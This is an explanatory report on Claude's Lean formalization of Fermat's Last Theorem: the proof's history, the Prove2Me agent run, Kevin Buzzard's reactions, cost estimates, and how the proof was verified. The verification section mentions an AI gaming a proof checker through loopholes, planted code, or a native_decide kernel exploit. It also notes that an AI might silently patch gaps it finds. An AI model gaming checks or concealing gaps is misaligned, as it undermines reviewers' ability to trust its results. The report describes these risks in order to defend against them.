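# Reactions to Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem

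## What Claude did and what had already been proved

Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT) is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved it in the 1990s. On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a version of the proof that a computer can check step by step. Its AI model Claude had written it in 11 days in a programming language called Lean, following a published account of Wiles's argument. Over the next three months, mathematicians and journalists commented on how significant this was, and many of them disagreed because they were talking about different things.

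For n = 2, solutions are easy to find, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that higher powers have none, and that he had a marvellous proof too long for the margin. Nobody has found a proof that he could have known. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. In June 1993 Wiles presented what he believed was a correct proof in three lectures at the Newton Institute in Cambridge. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles worked on it for a year, first alone and then with his former student Taylor. He had almost given up when he saw that an approach he had discarded would repair the argument. The repaired proof appeared in May 1995 and ran to 129 pages. According to Bailey's *AI software completes a formal proof of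 Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026), verifying it took months of painstaking work.

### What formalization involves

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, so they skip steps that a trained reader can supply and cite earlier papers for the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, estimates in his slides for a workshop talk that the full proof of FLT, with everything it depends on, would take 2,000 to 3,000 pages (Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*).

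Formalization means rewriting a known proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. Autoformalization is formalization done by an AI system. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that does the checking. A Lean proof has to contain every step, however trivial, and every earlier result it uses must be in Lean too. Some of those results are already in Mathlib, the main community library of formalized mathematics. By Buzzard's count, Mathlib held about 2.25 million lines of Lean in April 2026, after eight and a half years of work.

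Lean proofs ultimately rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Loosely, the first of the three standard axioms lets two statements that imply each other count as equal, the second lets one pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third says that when things are sorted into classes, related things land in the same class. An unfinished proof may also contain the word `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing piece that must be filled in before the proof is finished.

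A small example shows the parts. The following lines state that exponent 2, unlike the higher ones, does have a solution, and leave the proof out:

```lean
theorem exponent_two :
    ∃ a b c : Nat, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = c ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

The sign ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", and `Nat` is the type of the whole numbers from zero up. Everything between the theorem's name and `:=` is the statement. Lean compiles this but attaches a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. Here is the same statement with a proof:

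```lean
theorem exponent_two :
    ∃ a b c : Nat, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = c ^ 2 :=
  ⟨3, 4, 5, by decide, by decide, by decide, by decide⟩
```

The angle brackets hold three numbers and then a proof of each of the four conditions. The command `decide` proves a condition by calculation, which for the last condition means checking that 9 + 16 = 25. Lean expands all this into a complete formal object and passes it to its kernel, the small core program that checks proofs. In Lean, a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel checks that the object has the right type. If the 5 were changed to a 6, the last calculation would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

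If a Lean theorem said that a² + b² = c² has a solution but didn't require a, b and c to be greater than zero, the kernel would correctly accept the proof ⟨0, 0, 0, by decide⟩, since 0² + 0² = 0². But the theorem would no longer be the one anybody wanted. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the kernel checks whether AI-written Lean proofs fit their statements, but someone still has to judge whether the statements mean what they should. Claude's final theorem, reproduced in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026), includes the positivity conditions. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are greater than zero. Without those conditions it would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

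### Finding, writing, formalizing, checking

"Proving Fermat" can refer to any of four pieces of work, done by different people and machines about thirty years apart.

| Work | Who did it for FLT | When |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Wiles, with Taylor for the repair, building on Frey, Serre, Ribet, Mazur and others | 1993–1994 |
| Writing it for human readers | Wiles and Taylor in their papers; Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor in a long exposition | 1995 |
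| Formalizing it | Claude | August 2026 |
| Checking the formal version | Lean's kernel and separate checking programs | From August 2026 |

Any of these can happen without the next. In 1993 Wiles believed he had a proof, but his argument did not work. Claude's proof is complete, yet hardly anyone could learn the mathematics from it. Anthropic removed the comments before release because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. In an assessment printed in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude describes the result as "not readable as mathematics". Anthropic published a separate written walk-through for people. Formalizing the proof took Claude's agents 11 days, while checking it with a clean build of the finished code takes just under six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

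Finding a proof and formalizing one overlap a little in practice. A paper's argument may be awkward to put into Lean, and whoever formalizes it then has to look for another. On the fifth day, for instance, Claude needed to classify certain objects on a modular curve, got stuck on the geometric route, and found an algebraic one using a known theorem of John Milnor. This was nontrivial mathematical work, but the main theorem and the strategy for proving it were both decades old. Anthropic drew this distinction in its announcement, writing of FLT that "what's novel here is the verification", in contrast to recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis that had produced new mathematics.

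### The state of the project before August 2026

The Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing Wiles's proof about a decade after its publication. FLT was also on a 1999 list of the "top 100" mathematical theorems. Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, tracks which of them have been formalized on a well-known web page, *Formalizing 100 Theorems*. Wiedijk did not draw up the list and calls it "rather arbitrary". In 2022 the count stood at 98, and Buzzard (2022) remarked in *Formalising Fermat* that some entries are trivial and most of the others are undergraduate or master's-level mathematics. FLT was far harder than the others and became the last theorem on the list without a formal proof. The page now gives the fraction formalized as 100%.

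Buzzard had been leading a community effort to formalize FLT in Lean since 2024, with about £1 million over five years from the EPSRC, a British research funder. Anthropic writes that people expected the job to take years, and that the blueprint (a detailed plan of the proof in ordinary mathematical language) runs to 86 pages for the first phase alone. If anything, that estimate was optimistic, because the funded plan, which runs to 2029, was only to reduce FLT to theorems known by the end of the 1980s and to assume those theorems rather than prove them. According to Lean's page on the project, the effort also follows a more modern version of the argument than the one Wiles published.

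In April 2026, four months before Claude's run, Buzzard told a workshop in Exeter that he could not really see a path to formalizing all of FLT by 2029. AI systems were already formalizing large pieces of mathematics. The company Math Inc had just formalized a celebrated theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, producing 200,000 lines in a week. The objects in that theorem are easy to define, but FLT needs definitions that can take experts months to get right, many of them missing from Mathlib. Buzzard had asked an AI to define one such object, Hilbert modular forms. The first attempt was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right. He set the AI formalizers two challenges. One was a theorem that Barry Mazur proved in 1977, in 150 pages, and every known proof of FLT depends on that theorem.

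### The failed attempts and Prove2Me

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, set out to see how far Claude could get with FLT. The first attempts failed. The agents (copies of Claude working in parallel) had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, Peng's laboratory at Columbia, adds that they duplicated one another's work. Even so, about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from these attempts. That is some 700,000 lines, nearly a third of the size of Mathlib. The 11 days in Anthropic's timeline start on 7 August, when the agents began work on a new platform, so they exclude the time spent on the failed attempts.

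The new platform was Prove2Me, which Peng and colleagues at Columbia and elsewhere had built for formalization by many agents at once. It stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent posts a statement that ends in `sorry`. Any agent may then submit a proof or disproof, and the platform checks that the submission matches the statement exactly.

A proof may also import statements that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch, and illustrate it with the Sensitivity Conjecture, a theorem about high-dimensional cubes. One sketch derives the theorem from a few lemmas, and each lemma becomes a separate task. When all the lemmas have proofs, the platform automatically marks the main theorem as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so an agent can rely on a lemma staying the same. The links between statements form a graph that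 agents can use to find what is still unproved. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so that agents can search for a result before proving it again.

The platform's largest completed project by the end of July, a textbook on bandit algorithms (a topic in decision-making under uncertainty), was 151,000 lines long. Claude's proof of FLT is more than 80 times as long. People usually review a core of definitions and milestone lemmas before the platform's agents begin. For FLT, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and Claude's agents wrote the other statements and reviewed one another's.

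### The run of 7 to 17 August

The proof that Claude formalized works by contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. These numbers can be used to build an elliptic curve called the Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Mazur's work shows that a certain algebraic structure attached to this curve does not break into smaller pieces. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is a modular form of a particularly simple kind, "weight 2 and level 2". There are no such forms, so neither the curve nor the solution can exist.

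The platform had split this argument into separate statements, so the agents could work on all of it at once. According to Anthropic's timeline, they proved about 2,100 theorems on the second day and had proved more than 10,000 by the sixth. Their forecasts were far too cautious. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. They also found some false statements by reviewing one another's work, including a lemma that one agent had approved and another refuted on the last day by working out a case. At about 10 pm US Eastern time on 17 August, an agent proved the last open statement, and the parts of the argument that depended on it were completed within seconds, including FLT itself.

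People had written some of the proof. Claude adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization of FLT for regular primes. Buzzard points out in his Xena blog post *FLT* (2026) that Claude's version of Mazur's argument covers only primes from 17 upwards. The regular-primes formalization covers the smaller ones, since the first prime that is not regular is 37.

Anthropic gives these figures for the whole run:

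- Dozens of Claude agents took part, using an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.
- They produced about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text that a language model generates.
- They proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500.
- The code runs to 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib.

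The agents wrote six billion tokens, over 450 for each line of code, so most of their output must have been planning, reviewing and abandoned attempts. The line count also somewhat overstates the proof's size, because Claude estimates that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of material elsewhere in the project.

Anthropic says that Claude worked "largely autonomously", which seems fair for the mathematics done during the 11 days. People wrote none of it and contributed no Lean beyond the goal. Peng sent occasional messages about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and a request to finish the Mazur theorem soon. Others offered encouragement, and after the agents had finished the Mazur part, at least one human reviewer commented on which of his arguments they had followed. The 106 adapted files are a tiny share of the more than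 60,000.

The phrase fits the project as a whole less well. People picked the theorem, built the platform and moved the agents onto it when the first setup broke down. That move may have mattered more than any single instruction about the mathematics. The published record of these interventions comes from Anthropic, and Claude chose most of its excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

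## Kevin Buzzard's verdict

Journalists and bloggers quoted Kevin Buzzard on Claude's proof more than any other mathematician. He leads the project that had set out to formalize FLT, and on the day the news broke he published a blog post titled "FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it". Anthropic had sent him the code in advance, so he compiled it himself before commenting. He is the only outside mathematician whose opinion appears in Anthropic's announcement.

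Buzzard did his doctorate under Richard Taylor and was a graduate student when Wiles announced his proof of the theorem in 1993. According to his Xena post, he went to the first of Wiles's three lectures, found it incomprehensible, and skipped the other two to go on holiday with his new girlfriend. In 2026 he was at a music festival in Wales with the same girlfriend when a stranger emailed him about an "End-to-end Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem". He took the sender for a crank and found out about the formalization a week later, while working through nearly 1,000 unread messages.

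### His stake in the result

Buzzard has talked about formalizing a proof of FLT in Lean since 2017, and he wrote his grant proposal in 2023. *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Imperial College London's code page for the project, says that Taylor planned almost the whole route that the formalization follows. Buzzard was less than two years into his five years of funding when Claude's proof appeared, so he has a motive to stress how much work is left.

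Buzzard also has reasons to welcome the result. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mid-2026 Xena post, he recalls a midlife crisis nine years earlier, when he stopped trusting many mathematicians on technical details and discovered Lean. He has campaigned for proof assistants ever since. According to Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, he also runs a second project, in which his team is writing formal statements of hundreds of research-level theorems, partly as a dataset for autoformalization systems. Xena's *The Annals Challenge* presented 50 of these statements on 13 August, in the middle of Claude's run.

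These interests conflict. His earlier views are on record from the Exeter workshop in April, where he set out his aims and his doubts about AI.

### "Extraordinary" and "essentially nothing"

In Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard called the work an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". On his blog the same day, he wrote that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing". The remarks are compatible because the first is about autoformalization and the second is about mathematics.

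The blog remark concerns whether the proof of FLT is correct. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that it was, so a successful check could raise his confidence by at most a tenth of a percentage point. He says that most number theorists are 100% sure, and he attributes the difference to formalization, which has made him more paranoid than most about the literature. A failed check would have been sensational, but hardly anyone expected one. Buzzard had told the workshop in April that "everyone knows the proof is fine". He also saw no new ideas in Claude's version, which, as far as he understood the argument, follows the early literature faithfully and "adds nothing".

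That last phrase is a little too strong. Asher compared parts of the code with the papers behind it and found that some of Claude's intermediate results cover only Frey curves, while others use different definitions. Claude also replaced a geometric argument with an algebraic one on the fifth day of the run. None of this amounts to a new proof of FLT, and Asher did not establish any error in the papers. But where Claude proved only the special case that FLT needs, the general theorem in the literature remains unchecked.

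The praise is for what AI can formalize, and Buzzard had been much less sure about that earlier. In April he joked that he might take the grant money, go on a round-the-world cruise, come back in 2028 and have an AI formalize all of FLT in a week. An employee of Math Inc had apparently suggested on social media that he would soon stop laughing at such ideas. Buzzard replied in his slides that he had never laughed at them, but reserved the right to do so later. He seriously concluded that AI could not yet produce the definitions that FLT needs. He added that optimists would say the whole thing would be done within a year, and Claude finished it in a little over four months.

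Buzzard learned almost nothing about FLT from the run, but a great deal about AI. In his statement to Anthropic, he called the proof "multi-layered" and said that autoformalized code is "now robust enough to be built upon". Claude's agents had written many of the difficult definitions that he had thought out of reach in April, then used them to prove thousands of theorems.

Buzzard's April forecast may have failed partly because he was thinking of definitions good enough for Mathlib, which have to be general and convenient for other people to use. A proof of a single theorem can use narrow or eccentric definitions, and Lean will still accept it if the argument ends in the correct statement of FLT.

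### What remains of his project

Buzzard's main promise to the EPSRC was to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s. In April he compared this to formalizing the papers by Wiles and Taylor, about 150 pages in total, without their references. Claude also formalized what it needed from the references. Buzzard acknowledges that Claude's work achieves some of the grant's aims and goes well beyond what he had promised to formalize.

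Buzzard had also promised to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and produce what he calls a dynamic document, in which people can explore the modern proof. In April he described a diagram that starts from FLT and lets readers open each step to see what lies beneath it. Anthropic supplied web pages that he found easier to explore than the code, but they cover the older proof. He doubts that the company will build anything like his document, because he expects it to consider its job done.

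Buzzard's modern version of the proof also remains to be formalized. It uses ideas that Chandrashekhar Khare, Jean-Pierre Wintenberger and others developed in this century, whereas Claude followed the 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor.

Buzzard had already included all of this work in his Exeter talk, four months before the run, so he didn't come up with these aims after Claude formalized FLT first. He gave four reasons in the talk for formalizing FLT, and in one of them he mentioned the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures that connects number theory with highly symmetric functions called automorphic forms. These include the modular forms in Wiles's proof.

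| Buzzard's reason in April 2026 | Position after Claude's proof |
|---|---|
| To test what systems like Lean can do | Achieved, on a larger scale than he had planned |
| To teach Lean about the Langlands programme | Partly achieved, in code outside Mathlib |
| To make the proof interactive and explorable | Still to do for the modern proof |
| To check that everything in the proof is right | Achieved for the 1995 version |

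Claude's code is unlikely to save Buzzard much of the Mathlib work. Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, discusses this in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathlib does not currently accept AI reviews, and human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor. About 3,000 proposed changes are open, more than 600 of them active in the review queue. The Next Web concludes that none of Claude's 13 million lines can currently enter Mathlib. Even willing reviewers would struggle with a submission five times the size of the library. Somebody would have to pick out the useful definitions and rewrite them, which is close to what the EPSRC is already paying Buzzard to do.

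### His forecasts

Buzzard is excited mostly about what comes next. He argues that if a swarm of AI agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, mathematicians will start to formalize new research "on the fly". One sign of this came on 21 November, when he published a guest post by the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*. It explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results. In his introduction, Buzzard writes that in 2024 he would probably not have believed such a description of life in 2026. Taylor's method shows that the practice is possible, but not how many mathematicians have taken it up.

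He also expects refereeing to become "far less painful". Referees now spend months checking whether each step of a long paper follows, and a computer could do that instead. In his statement to Anthropic, he extends the idea to mathematics written by language models, which people currently check at great expense.

His later writing shows how much work people would still have to do. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he looks at the 290 or so papers with Lean code among the 722 that OpenAI released in October. In around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.) For some theorems, the definitions needed to understand the statement run to thousands of lines. A referee may therefore have to check definitions instead of the argument. That should usually be less work, but the referee must know both the mathematics and Lean.

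In the forecast closest to his own field, Buzzard expects machines to "ruthlessly flag" incomplete arguments in the Langlands programme, and he wants to see exactly what various important proofs take for granted. He calls himself paranoid about the state of the programme's literature, where some papers assume results that are merely "known to the experts". Lean requires any such result to be either proved or openly declared as an assumption.

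Claude's proof is only a small test of Buzzard's worry about gaps in the literature. It includes the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, a result from the Langlands programme that Wiles used as a starting point, and that part held up. But FLT is probably the wrong place to look for gaps, because number theorists have studied its proof for three decades, and Buzzard is worried about work that has had far fewer readers. An AI that finds a gap may also repair it without telling anyone. Claude's agents were trying to finish a proof of FLT, so they had little reason to record every weak passage in the literature. People who want to know where the gaps are would have to ask the AI explicitly to report them.

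### Did Anthropic spend more than £1 million?

Buzzard noted that he had received £1 million for five years while Anthropic had taken 11 days, "but I do wonder if they spent more money". Anthropic has not published a cost, but its figure of six billion output tokens allows an estimate at the price of Claude Fable 5.1, the comparable public model. In Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on 31 August, Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens. The same base price appears in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The Next Web did the multiplication:

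6,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $300,000

Xataka On's *Mathematicians took 300 years to prove Fermat's last theorem* puts Buzzard's grant at nearly $1.2 million, about four times what Anthropic spent on output alone. The Next Web points out that the figure for Anthropic is illustrative, since nobody billed the company and running a model costs it less than the list price.

The biggest omission is the cost of input. Agents read far more than they write, because they reread their instructions, notes and code at almost every step. Customers pay $10 per million tokens for new input to Fable 5.1, but only $0.25 for text that the system has recently processed and kept in a cache. The following rough estimate uses these prices and an assumed amount of reading, and does not come from Anthropic or Buzzard. If an agent rereads 100,000 cached tokens each time it writes 500, it reads 200 tokens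 for every one it writes, or 1.2 trillion over the whole run. At $0.25 per million, that adds $300,000 and brings the total to $600,000. Cached input for the older Fable 5 costs $1 per million, so the same reading would cost $1.2 million and the total would be $1.5 million, more than Buzzard's grant.

Several other costs are missing from the estimate:

- the failed attempts before 7 August
- the computers that compiled and checked the Lean files
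- the salaries of Peng and the other people involved
- the development of Prove2Me, and the training of the model

In his April talk, Buzzard said a team at Meta had formalized a 700-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics for about $100,000, which he put at around $200 a page. At that rate, formalizing the 2,000 to 3,000 pages behind FLT would cost $400,000 to $600,000. The comparison is rough, since FLT is much harder than the textbook, but AI had also improved by August.

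At public prices, Anthropic's computing bill for the successful run was therefore probably between a few hundred thousand dollars and the amount of Buzzard's grant. With salaries and failed attempts included, the answer to his question could well be yes. The comparison is uneven in any case, because the £1 million also pays for additions to Mathlib and a guide for human readers, and three of the grant's five years were still to come. Repeating the run is also getting cheaper. Anthropic's list price for *Claude Fable 5.2* is $40 per million output tokens, which would reduce the $300,000 to $240,000.

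### How others retold his position

The Next Web gave one of the fuller accounts. It complained that most coverage had reported only the first half of Buzzard's verdict, the part about mathematics, and it explained the second half, his remaining aims and the difference between discovery and verification. Its headline and opening are less careful. The headline calls him "the man paid to prove Fermat by hand", although the EPSRC was paying him to formalize part of a known proof on a computer. The opening reports him as saying that the result "tells us nothing about mathematics", but he had written "essentially nothing", and he expected mathematicians to learn a good deal about their literature from the method.

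The article also simplifies parts of Anthropic's account. It describes the human input as "two sentences" in a subheading, but the two messages it quotes are Anthropic's examples of Peng's occasional instructions. It also treats the move to Prove2Me as the only difference between failure and success, with the same model throughout. Anthropic credits the platform, but its announcement does not state that everything else stayed the same.

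Bailey made a plainer mistake, writing that Buzzard's team had started its project "just a few weeks ago" and expected it to take at least five years. The team had already been working for nearly two years, so Bailey's account wrongly suggests that Claude overtook a team that had barely started. The five-year estimate also covered only reducing the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

### October and November

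Buzzard's next long post, *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), appeared on the Xena blog on 1 October. It is about AI and mathematics in general, and was written after OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations and the news that the company was holding back further results. He sorts his colleagues' reactions into the stages of grief and says he wakes up every morning excited about the future of the field. According to *Reseña de «To grieve, or not to grieve? (Mathematics and AI)»* (Alonso, 2026), he also criticizes OpenAI's secrecy as a form of censorship that leaves mathematicians wasting time on solved problems.

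Buzzard returned to FLT on 16 October in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement with six other experts in formalization. The statement recalls that he "cheerfully lauded" Claude's result while declaring that he would continue his own project. It calls the accomplishment impressive but says the code "probably has little ongoing value". It argues that because nobody seriously doubted the theorem, a formal proof is worth only what people can do with it beyond confirming that the theorem is correct.

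After Math Inc formalized the sphere-packing results, the original project team tried to clean up the AI-generated code but found it easier to throw it away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues say that a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than none, because a large, unused library could discourage people from doing the job properly. They do not say that Claude's formalization of FLT is an example.

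The October joint statement is less favorable than what Buzzard told Anthropic in September, when he said that such code was robust enough to build upon. The two judgments are compatible if he meant in September that Claude could build on its own work, as it did through thousands of theorems, and the joint statement means that people are unlikely to. Still, his September statement gave little sign that he would soon sign the October one. The joint statement may partly reflect his co-authors' views, and by then he had also seen OpenAI release hundreds of papers at once, many of them close to unreadable. In both months, though, he was impressed that Claude could formalize the proof and planned to continue with his own version.

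## Whether the computer check can be trusted

Neither Buzzard nor his co-authors disputed that Claude's code proves FLT. They were relying on Lean's check, which can mislead in three ways: the formal statement may not match the intended theorem, the proof may depend on an unproved assumption, or the checking program may have a bug.

How much testing a proof needs depends on where it comes from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of Lean's official manual, distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which may exploit bugs or trick the reader. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The label is a precaution, since an AI system trying to get a proof accepted may find a loophole that no mathematician would look for. Nobody has refereed Claude's 13 million lines as mathematics, so they need the strictest tests.

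### The right theorem

Somebody still has to read the formal statement, but for FLT this is easy. Best, Birkbeck and colleagues (2024), in *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*, quote Mathlib's version for a single exponent p:

```lean
∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ p + b ^ p ≠ c ^ p
```

The sign ∀ means "for all", → means "implies", and ℕ is another notation for `Nat`. The full theorem makes this claim for every exponent from 3 upwards. Claude's version requires a, b and c to be positive rather than nonzero, which is equivalent in ℕ. Anthropic's build also derives Mathlib's statement from Claude's, so readers don't have to rely on Claude's wording.

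A statement can also look right and mean something else. Lean lets programmers change its notation, so a dishonest file could redefine the sign ^ before stating the theorem. The comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, guards against this. The user first writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A "solution" file contains the same theorem with its proof. According to the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, it then does the following:

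1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which keeps any harmful code in them away from the rest of the computer.
2. It checks that every definition behind the statement is the same in both files.
3. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
4. It runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel again.

Anthropic used a comparator to check Claude's proof against a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and the proof passed. In its announcement, the company says the comparator matched Claude's statement to Mathlib's. Strictly, the comparator matched it to the challenge file, and the build separately derived Mathlib's statement, but the outcome is the same.

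Buzzard compiled the code and ran the comparator himself, and reported on the Xena blog that "it checks out". He says the code has over 13.4 million lines and takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. A clean build takes just under six hours. Claude's code is about six times as long as Mathlib, so its average line takes more than three times as long to compile. One likely reason is that about 11,700 files set their own limits on how much computation Lean may do, some of them 2,000 times the default. A higher limit lets Lean run longer before stopping, but doesn't change what counts as a valid proof.

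Buzzard is an expert from outside Anthropic, but his test was not fully independent, because Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 500 GB of memory. He also mentions compiling the solution before running the comparator, which the tool's documentation warns against because harmful code could alter the challenge file. Both points matter only if someone planted code to deceive him, and nothing suggests that anyone did.

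### Hidden gaps

An unproved step can hide deep inside a long proof. In this example, the main result looks finished:

```lean
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry

theorem main_result : 5 = 2 + 2 := helper.symm

#print axioms main_result
```

Lean warns about the `sorry` in `helper`, but `main_result` gets the blue check marks that the editor shows beside an accepted theorem. The last line lists every axiom that `main_result` depends on, directly or through other theorems. Lean treats a `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`, so `sorryAx` appears in the list. Any axiom that an author has added also appears if `main_result` depends on it, which matters because a single false axiom can be enough to prove anything.

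This test was essential for FLT because Prove2Me accepts proofs that rest on statements not yet proved. If one agent had derived A from B and another had derived B from A, each proof would have passed on its own, even though the reasoning was circular. When the platform marked FLT as proved on 17 August, Claude told the project's readers that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

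The next morning, Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later they built them as one Lean project, which Claude had expected to take about a week of extra work. A single build rules out circular reasoning, because a Lean proof can use only theorems that Lean has already accepted. The team set the build to fail if there was a `sorry` anywhere or if the final theorem depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and the build passed.

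Agents wrote some false lemmas during the run. A false lemma can waste an agent's time, but as long as Lean's kernel works, Lean will not accept a proof of it, so the finished theorem cannot depend on it.

### Every exponent

Claude's main argument does not work for every exponent, so the proof has to combine several arguments. They only need to cover exponent 4 and the odd primes, because every n greater than 2 either has an odd prime factor or is a power of 2 divisible by 4, and a solution for n also gives a solution for any divisor of n. For example, a¹⁵ + b¹⁵ = c¹⁵ is the same equation as (a³)⁵ + (b³)⁵ = (c³)⁵, so if exponent 5 has no solutions, neither does exponent 15.

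Fermat proved the case of exponent 4, and Mathlib already contained a proof of it. For large primes, Claude uses the Frey curve and Mazur's work. Mazur's argument involves an element whose order (the smallest number of copies that add up to zero) is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms. The argument works only if this numerator is greater than 1, so it works for p = 17, where the fraction is 16/12 = 4/3, but fails for p = 13, where it is 12/12 = 1.

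In general it fails when p − 1 divides 12, which among the odd primes means 3, 5, 7 and 13. In Anthropic's notes on the run, 11 is also covered, whereas Buzzard starts at 17. The difference doesn't affect FLT, because a much older method covers every odd prime below 17.

Ernst Kummer found that method, which applies to regular primes, in 1847. For a prime p, take a complex number ζ, other than 1, for which ζᵖ = 1, and form all the numbers you can make from ζ and the integers by adding, subtracting and multiplying. In this number system, a number may break into irreducible factors in more than one way. The class number measures how far unique factorization fails, and equals 1 when it does not fail. The prime p is regular if it does not divide the class number. Conrad's notes, *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes*, give the class number as 1 for every prime up to 19, so those primes are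 regular. For p = 23 the class number is 3, and 23 is still regular because it does not divide 3. For p = 37, the first irregular prime, the class number is 37.

The new number system is useful because it splits the left side of Fermat's equation into factors:

xᵖ + yᵖ = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y)…(x + ζᵖ⁻¹y)

By assumption this product equals zᵖ. If positive whole numbers with no common factors multiply to a pth power, each is itself a pth power. Kummer wanted a similar conclusion for the factors above, and regularity makes it possible even where unique factorization fails, apart from some awkward extra factors called units.

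Buzzard's post links to a paper by Best, Birkbeck and Brasca (2023), *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes*, which formalizes only half of Kummer's theorem, the case in which p divides none of x, y and z. The 2024 paper by Best and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, completes the proof using a difficult lemma about units. Applying the theorem to a particular prime in Lean also requires a proof that the prime is regular, which is difficult because class numbers are hard to compute. The 2024 paper reports such proofs for 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

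| Exponent | Argument | Who formalized it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fermat's own | Already in Mathlib |
| 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | Kummer's, for regular primes | Best and colleagues |
| Primes from 17 upwards | Wiles's, with the Frey curve | Claude |
| Every other n above 2 | A solution would give one for 4 or an odd prime | Follows from the cases above |

Kummer's method could never have proved FLT alone, because there are infinitely many irregular primes.

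Lean also checked that the parts of the proof fit together. The final theorem covers every exponent n from 3 upwards, so if Claude's agents had left out the case n = 13, for instance, Lean's kernel would have rejected the proof.

### Faults in Lean

On 9 September, five days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny, nonsensical proof of FLT that Lean 4.33.1 had marked with blue check marks. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how the proof exploits a fault in Lean.

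The trick relies on `native_decide`, a faster alternative to the `decide` command. With `decide`, the kernel does the calculation, whereas `native_decide` makes Lean run compiled code outside the kernel and add the answer as an axiom. The two methods should always agree, but Trail of Bits found a case where they did not, in a function that extracts a piece of a text. For a one-byte piece starting at an extremely large position, the function's definition in Lean gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original text. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement.

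Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It affects all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch after five days. The test version 4.34.0-rc1 includes the repair.

The project had moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 before publication, so Claude's proof was on an affected version, but the fault has no bearing on the proof. For the false proof, `#print axioms` lists the three standard axioms and a fourth added by `native_decide`, while Claude's proof depends only on the standard three. A comparator run that permits only those three would have rejected the false proof.

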